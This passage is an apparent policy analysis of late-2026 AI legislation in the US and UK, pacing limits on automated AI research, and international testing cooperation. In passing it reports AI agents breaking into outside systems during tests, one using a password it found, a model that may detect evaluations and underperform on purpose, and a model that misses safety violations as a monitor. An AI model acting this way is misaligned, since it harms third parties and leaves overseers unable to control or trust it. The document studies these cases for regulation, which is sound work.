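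The two systems may become connected, because the Commission's power to demand documents could easily extend to an auditor's report on the controls around a model sold in Europe. An audit that has no legal consequences in the United States could then become evidence in the European Union. That would make the accord more useful than intended, but it would also give companies a reason to prefer auditors who put very little in writing.

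## The bills of late 2026: power to block models and to limit automated AI research

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. One of them would also let the government limit how fast companies develop more capable models and how much of the research they hand over to AI.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan later revised it. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

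*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department in charge of evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have permanently displaced some state rules.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
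| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Point of control | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve a model before release | Government tests a model before internal use or release, and can block release |
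| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Conditions for a licence | Binding, set by the government |

A compute threshold like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could weaken any of these bills, because it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act

The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described the July version as "a visibility bill at heart", with emergency powers as the "big stick". That description is still fair, since private verification organisations would examine the largest developers and the government could act on what they found.

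Without a binding federal standard, each organisation would have to decide for itself what counts as safe enough. One might accept a monitor that catches 90% of agents' attempts to break into outside systems, while another might insist on 99%. A company free to choose between them would have a reason to hire the first. The regulator could discourage this by withdrawing licences from lenient organisations, but it would then be setting a standard case by case. The advantage of leaving the standard to the organisations is speed, since they can change their tests as soon as a new kind of failure appears.

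Trahan's revision also changed the bill's politics. Preemption was the main benefit the July bill offered companies in return for new duties. Obernolte, the July bill's Republican lead sponsor, has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would create a licensing system, in which developers would need government approval before selling a model. The difference between licensing and a power to block models matters most when officials are slow. If the government can only block models, one that officials have not examined can go on sale. Licensing protects the public from that risk, but developers have to wait when the regulator is overworked.

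The shortage of qualified auditors would also have a different effect. Under the FRONTIER Act it would mostly lead to weaker checks, but under the MONITOR Act it could hold up releases. The number of review teams needed is roughly:

teams = applications per year × weeks per review / 52

If six developers each released a model every two months and a review took six weeks, five teams could review them all. If every monthly update needed approval as well, nine teams would be needed. Exempting updates would save time, but a later version of a model can be much more capable than an earlier one, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

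Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A law could improve on that approach by giving developers known criteria and a settled procedure, which Anthropic did not have when it lost the use of two models in June.

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised an idea better suited to that problem, "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", and said that legislation should require them everywhere. Verification organisations could do this monitoring if they had staff on site while a model was being developed.

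### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

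Testing before internal use is the draft's biggest advantage over the other two bills. The evaluators could see whether a company had switched on its monitors and how much access it gave its agents. METR's staff at Anthropic can do some of this, but they are there by invitation, whereas a company could not send government evaluators away after an unfavourable report.

The definition of internal use would still matter. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and a developer could argue that testing comes before any deployment. The government's tests could also go wrong, as AISI's did in July 2026 when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. American evaluators working in several companies at once would need test networks at least as secure as those they required of developers, and the government would have to compete with those developers to hire the evaluators.

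The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Nobody meant the sales-report agent to break into a supplier's server, so the main anti-hacking law would probably not help the supplier. Under SAFE, the supplier could seek compensation from the company that developed the model. That right would be valuable even if officials never heard about the break-in.

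It is less obvious how the developer and the customer should share the cost. The company using the agent had left an administrator's password where the agent could find it. Customers would have less reason to restrict what their agents can reach if the developer always paid, and the developer would have less reason to train models not to use passwords they happen to find if it could always blame the customer. A court would probably need the agent's records to decide who could have prevented the harm most easily.

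### How dangerous a model must be

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes SAFE's emergency power as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On its face, that wording could cover an agent that breaks into one company after another without injuring anyone.

Anthropic proposed a narrower power in a draft bill circulated to lawmakers in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses similar figures mostly to determine what a company must assess and report,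 while the draft bill would use them to determine whether the government could act.

AI safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already is. That could happen if courts read a narrow new power as a limit on the broader powers officials use now. Anthropic can reply that a high threshold protects developers from political decisions, which is a reasonable concern for a company the government has already restricted. But there may be no evidence that a model could cause a billion dollars of damage until it has already done some damage.

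### The pacing clause

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It would allow CAISI to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" used to develop them. CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

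Much depends on who sets the limits. If each company sets its own and CAISI only checks compliance, the rule would resemble California's safety frameworks, and companies would tend to pick limits they already expected to meet. If CAISI sets them, it must decide how fast is too fast, and there is no agreed answer. CAISI would also have to decide how to measure "capabilities", "inputs" and "oversight".

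Inputs are the easiest to count, and the most obvious one is computing power. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so what matters is effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in computing used × growth in efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If CAISI froze the computing used to train frontier models, effective compute would still grow at that rate. To hold that growth to a doubling each year, a company would have to cut its training compute by two-thirds annually, leaving a ninth of the original amount after two years. Few companies would accept that, and a limit on training runs would not stop the research that makes training more efficient.

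CAISI could instead limit all the computing a company uses for research and training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers, whether human or AI, need chips to test their ideas. This limit would be harder to evade but also harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. CAISI would need records of how each chip was used, which its evaluators inside the company could get.

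A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly. One candidate is task length, which AISI already tracks for cybersecurity. If CAISI allowed that length to triple in a year, the shortest permitted doubling time would be:

12 / log₂(3) ≈ 7.6 months

AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months would have met the limit, but its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would have broken it. Some of the difference was real acceleration, but a company facing a penalty would dispute every assumption behind the estimate. The best models also soon became too capable for AISI's longest tasks to measure.

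Capabilities can also jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated attack. A developer discovers such a jump only after much of the training is done, so it could break the limit by accident. The developer could reduce that risk by pausing training at intervals to test the unfinished model. But a company close to its limit would have little incentive to draw out the model's best performance, and the model might detect the test and perform below its ability.

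Human oversight is the hardest of the three to measure. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure is useful, but it does not measure how closely people checked the changes. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have an average of 72 seconds for each. CAISI could learn more by planting flaws in some of the changes and counting how many the reviewers caught. It could also reserve a few decisions for people, such as whether to start a large training run or what to train the next model to do.

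Two other proposals would collect information without setting limits. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Congress would do well to pass a measure like this first, because CAISI would struggle to set a sensible limit without a record of how fast research had been moving.

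### Is AI research speeding up?

The worry about recursive self-improvement is that each generation of AI makes the next one arrive sooner. This could happen because AI systems can add an enormous amount of research labour, but ideas may get harder to find, and experiments still need time and chips.

A simple model shows how much is at stake. Let the first doubling of some measure of capability take 12 months, and let each later doubling take r times as long as the one before. The total time for n doublings is:

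12 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) months

If the two effects cancel out, r is 1 and ten doublings take ten years. If AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty and r is 0.8, they take about four and a half years, and the last takes about seven weeks. If the growing difficulty outweighs AI's help and r is 1.1, they take about 16 years. Nobody knows the value of r, and it could change. But in the fast case, a regulator that received reports every three months, as California normally does on internal use, would be too late to respond. This is the best argument for creating a power to set limits before anyone can show it is needed.

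Many people who build these systems take the possibility of fast progress seriously. In a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in promising to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models.

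Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, an experiment that directly interrupts the process by which each model helps to build the next.

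The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not agreed to stop theirs. The estimate supports Amodei's wish for a wider slowdown, because one company acting alone achieves so little. It also suggests that a law restricting only large training runs might delay dangerous capabilities very little, even if every company obeyed it.

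Google DeepMind's October report is the main evidence that AI is not yet accelerating its own development. The company found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

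Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, progress might have slowed without AI's help, and a steady trend would hide a large contribution from AI. The situation may also have changed between October and November. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's own index which explanation is right, and this is a good reason to require disclosure.

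In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They call for reforming institutions and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

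If they are right, Congress might achieve more by helping hospitals and banks repair their systems than by limiting developers. Better defences would also work against foreign and open-weight models, which an American limit would not reach. But they would do less against a model that sabotages its own developer's research, because that damage happens before the model reaches anyone else. Choosing what research to pursue is also an open-ended task, so the gap these authors describe may be one reason for Google's finding, though it would be risky to assume the gap will last.

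An American limit could also cost the United States its lead. In mid-2026 the leading open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If American developers moved at half their previous speed and their rivals did not slow down, the gap would close in:

lead / (1 − ½) = twice the lead, or 8 to 14 months

The gap would last longer if rivals depend on copying American advances, since there would be fewer to copy. Still, CAISI would struggle to keep a strict limit in force for years unless China had a similar one. Giving CAISI the power to set a limit is easier to justify than using that power immediately, particularly if CAISI has to show that research is accelerating before it acts.

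### Prospects in the next Congress

The three bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before this session ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, so the Republican leaders who kept AI safety bills from a vote will no longer set the schedule.

A bill still needs Republican support because most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax" that month, could also veto a bill.

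SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none. Maloy made a moderate case for it in the statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. Other Republicans could accept that reasoning without supporting limits on research. In an op-ed for the newsletter Transformer, Republican Rep. Nathaniel Moran argued that the party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. A poll by the newsletter found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

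The pacing clause is probably the part negotiators are most likely to drop, since it restricts companies even when nobody has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Some Democrats want to go further. Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That could make SAFE's adjustable limits look like a compromise, or lead Republicans to treat any limit as a first step towards a ban. Companies may also ask Congress to override state laws again in exchange for their support.

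Even if SAFE passed unchanged, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, because the government would need time to write standards and hire evaluators. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. If the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold during the delay. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

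## Britain's call for human control and the search for common rules, late 2026

By September 2026, British ministers had been promising a law on the most powerful AI models for more than two years. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), made up of MPs and peers, called for such a law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. But Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, said on 30 November that he wanted governments to agree on international principles first.

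### The case for a British bill

The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Most of the harms it heard about came from how people and organisations use AI, such as fake sexual images of women and girls, or software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. These are not autonomy risks, but the committee found a legal gap that also matters for autonomy risk. British law mostly applies when someone uses AI, and developers can pass liability on to customers who know much less about the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that no regulator can test a model before release or prevent the release.

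The bill would set stricter duties for riskier systems and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update than statutes. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance, and everyone in their supply chain, including the developer, would have to look for and prevent such harms. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the regulator could take systems off the market and that the committee saw the EU AI Act as a useful starting point.

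The committee also wanted to ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control". This ban would be narrower than the first definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, because a model would not be illegal just for being good at many tasks. But a regulator would need a reliable test of whether a system can evade control, and AISI's public scores on self-replication date from summer 2025. The ban would probably not cover the sales-report agent that broke into a supplier's server, since that agent was not especially powerful. The duty to look for harms might cover it, if the law classed such agents as high-risk.

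The government replied on 20 November, a few days after its two-month deadline, and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its position had been more open in September, when the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

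The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), two days before the government's reply. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's controls on frontier AI. It praised AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention.

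### What AISI told the prime minister

Burnham made his announcement to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. The day before, he had received a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

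*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the warning. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This figure measures how much researchers used agents, not how much useful work the agents did. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, although "led" could mean anything from choosing an experiment to running one that a person had designed.

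AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AI may be poor at supervising other AI. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When the testers also showed it the chain of thought (the written reasoning), it missed them in 51%. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected it was being tested, so it could behave differently in ordinary use.

The official text, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), defines Burnham's phrase "tipping point" as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham said the world could be approaching that moment. In the hearing he went further, telling MPs, "We're at the tipping point" (quoted in Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). The letter better supports his more cautious statement.

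Burnham also cited a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are good reasons to repair government systems, but they are evidence of misuse rather than of anyone losing control of a model.

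### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Burnham had promised in September to use it to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He now named the agreement the Manchester Compact and gave it four principles. The table compares these principles with the ten gaps that the business committee had listed.

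| Principle | What Burnham asked for | Gap it would most clearly address |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Weak controls on training, internal use and containment |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No compulsory incident reports |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks | No independent check on safety claims |
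| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get it | Possibly weak safeguards for open-weight release |

The principles leave out most of the powers the committee wanted. They would not give a government the right to see a model or stop its release, and they do not mention compensation or whistleblowers. They also set no threshold for how reliably people must be able to step in.

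Burnham told MPs that, under the verification principle, the experts could work inside the AI companies, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic. But Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, complained in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Other governments could not rely much on inspectors who need a company's permission to publish, so the compact would need rules on what a company may remove.

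Byrne welcomed the principles, which resemble his committee's. Burnham said that some people at the leading developers had told him intervention was needed and were worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. The support he described was for intervention in general rather than for a particular rule. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run on the day of the hearing.

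Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before G20 members meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The aim is to agree the compact at the Manchester summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to act sooner.

### Principles first, or a law first

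When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before it. The best argument for this order is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. A developer that disliked a British law could delay its products in Britain more easily than in the EU, because Britain has about 70 million people and the EU about 450 million. Rules that match those of other countries would also cost companies less to follow.

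This argument is weaker for several of the ten gaps. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could protect whistleblowers there without waiting for anyone. A duty to report incidents would add little work for companies that already report to Brussels or California. Britain would have more influence over an international standard if it had a working law of its own.

Waiting also has a drawback. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete will be almost six times as long by the Manchester summit, and a British bill would come later still. *AI*, a briefing from the digital rights charity Glitch, notes that a later King's Speech left out the promised bill and announced a "Regulating for Growth Bill" instead.

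The government's main legislation for now is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital and staff detected it, the hospital would have to report it, but the bill is not aimed at the agent's developer. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

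### What the testing bodies share

The three governments could agree on common rules more easily if they trusted one another's tests. The closest ties are between AISI and CAISI. Under a memorandum of understanding from April 2024, they planned to develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' abilities and risks, and exchange staff. Washington suspended a wider technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 because of trade disputes, but the two bodies later tested Kimi K3 together.

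The EU's AI Office began a technical dialogue with the American institute in 2024. It also belongs to an international network of testing bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November of that year. The network then had ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Members have run trial tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done.

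Methods are easier to share than findings about a particular company. The AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees that they will protect it. AISI and CAISI might not qualify, since neither is a regulator. A developer can avoid this problem by sending the same documents to the Commission, AISI and CAISI.

The AI Act has no procedure for accepting a British or American test of a general-purpose model as proof of compliance. A developer can include the result in its Model Report, and the AI Office then decides how much weight to give it. Automatic acceptance would be premature, because small choices in test settings can change a result completely, as AISI found when it lifted its limit on tokens. Agreement on these settings would be a modest but useful first outcome of the Manchester talks.

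### American pressure on European rules

CAISI's task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation makes cooperation awkward, because it could extend to the rules its European partner enforces.

The Trump administration has also used trade policy against EU digital rules. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. The main targets were laws on competition and online content, which affect Google, Apple, Meta and X. In spring 2025, the US mission to the EU had also sent a letter objecting to the AI code of practice, but the Commission published the code that July.

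The pressure has not changed the text of the rules on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus did not amend them, and European companies had themselves lobbied for its delay to the rules on high-risk systems. Pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission applies the general-purpose rules, which would be much harder to detect. Both companies whose answers the Commission was assessing in December are American, so a decision not to investigate them would raise suspicion even if the legal reasons were sound.

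### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, who had used it after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

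Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to the promise, or even show that both understood it the same way. Human involvement in a military decision is also different from human control of a model. An officer could approve every strike an AI system proposed without being able to tell that the system had stopped following its instructions.

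After a summit in September, the United States took the more practical step of announcing a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but only if US officials knew about the break-in, and in July OpenAI took ten days to notice that its own agents had broken out.
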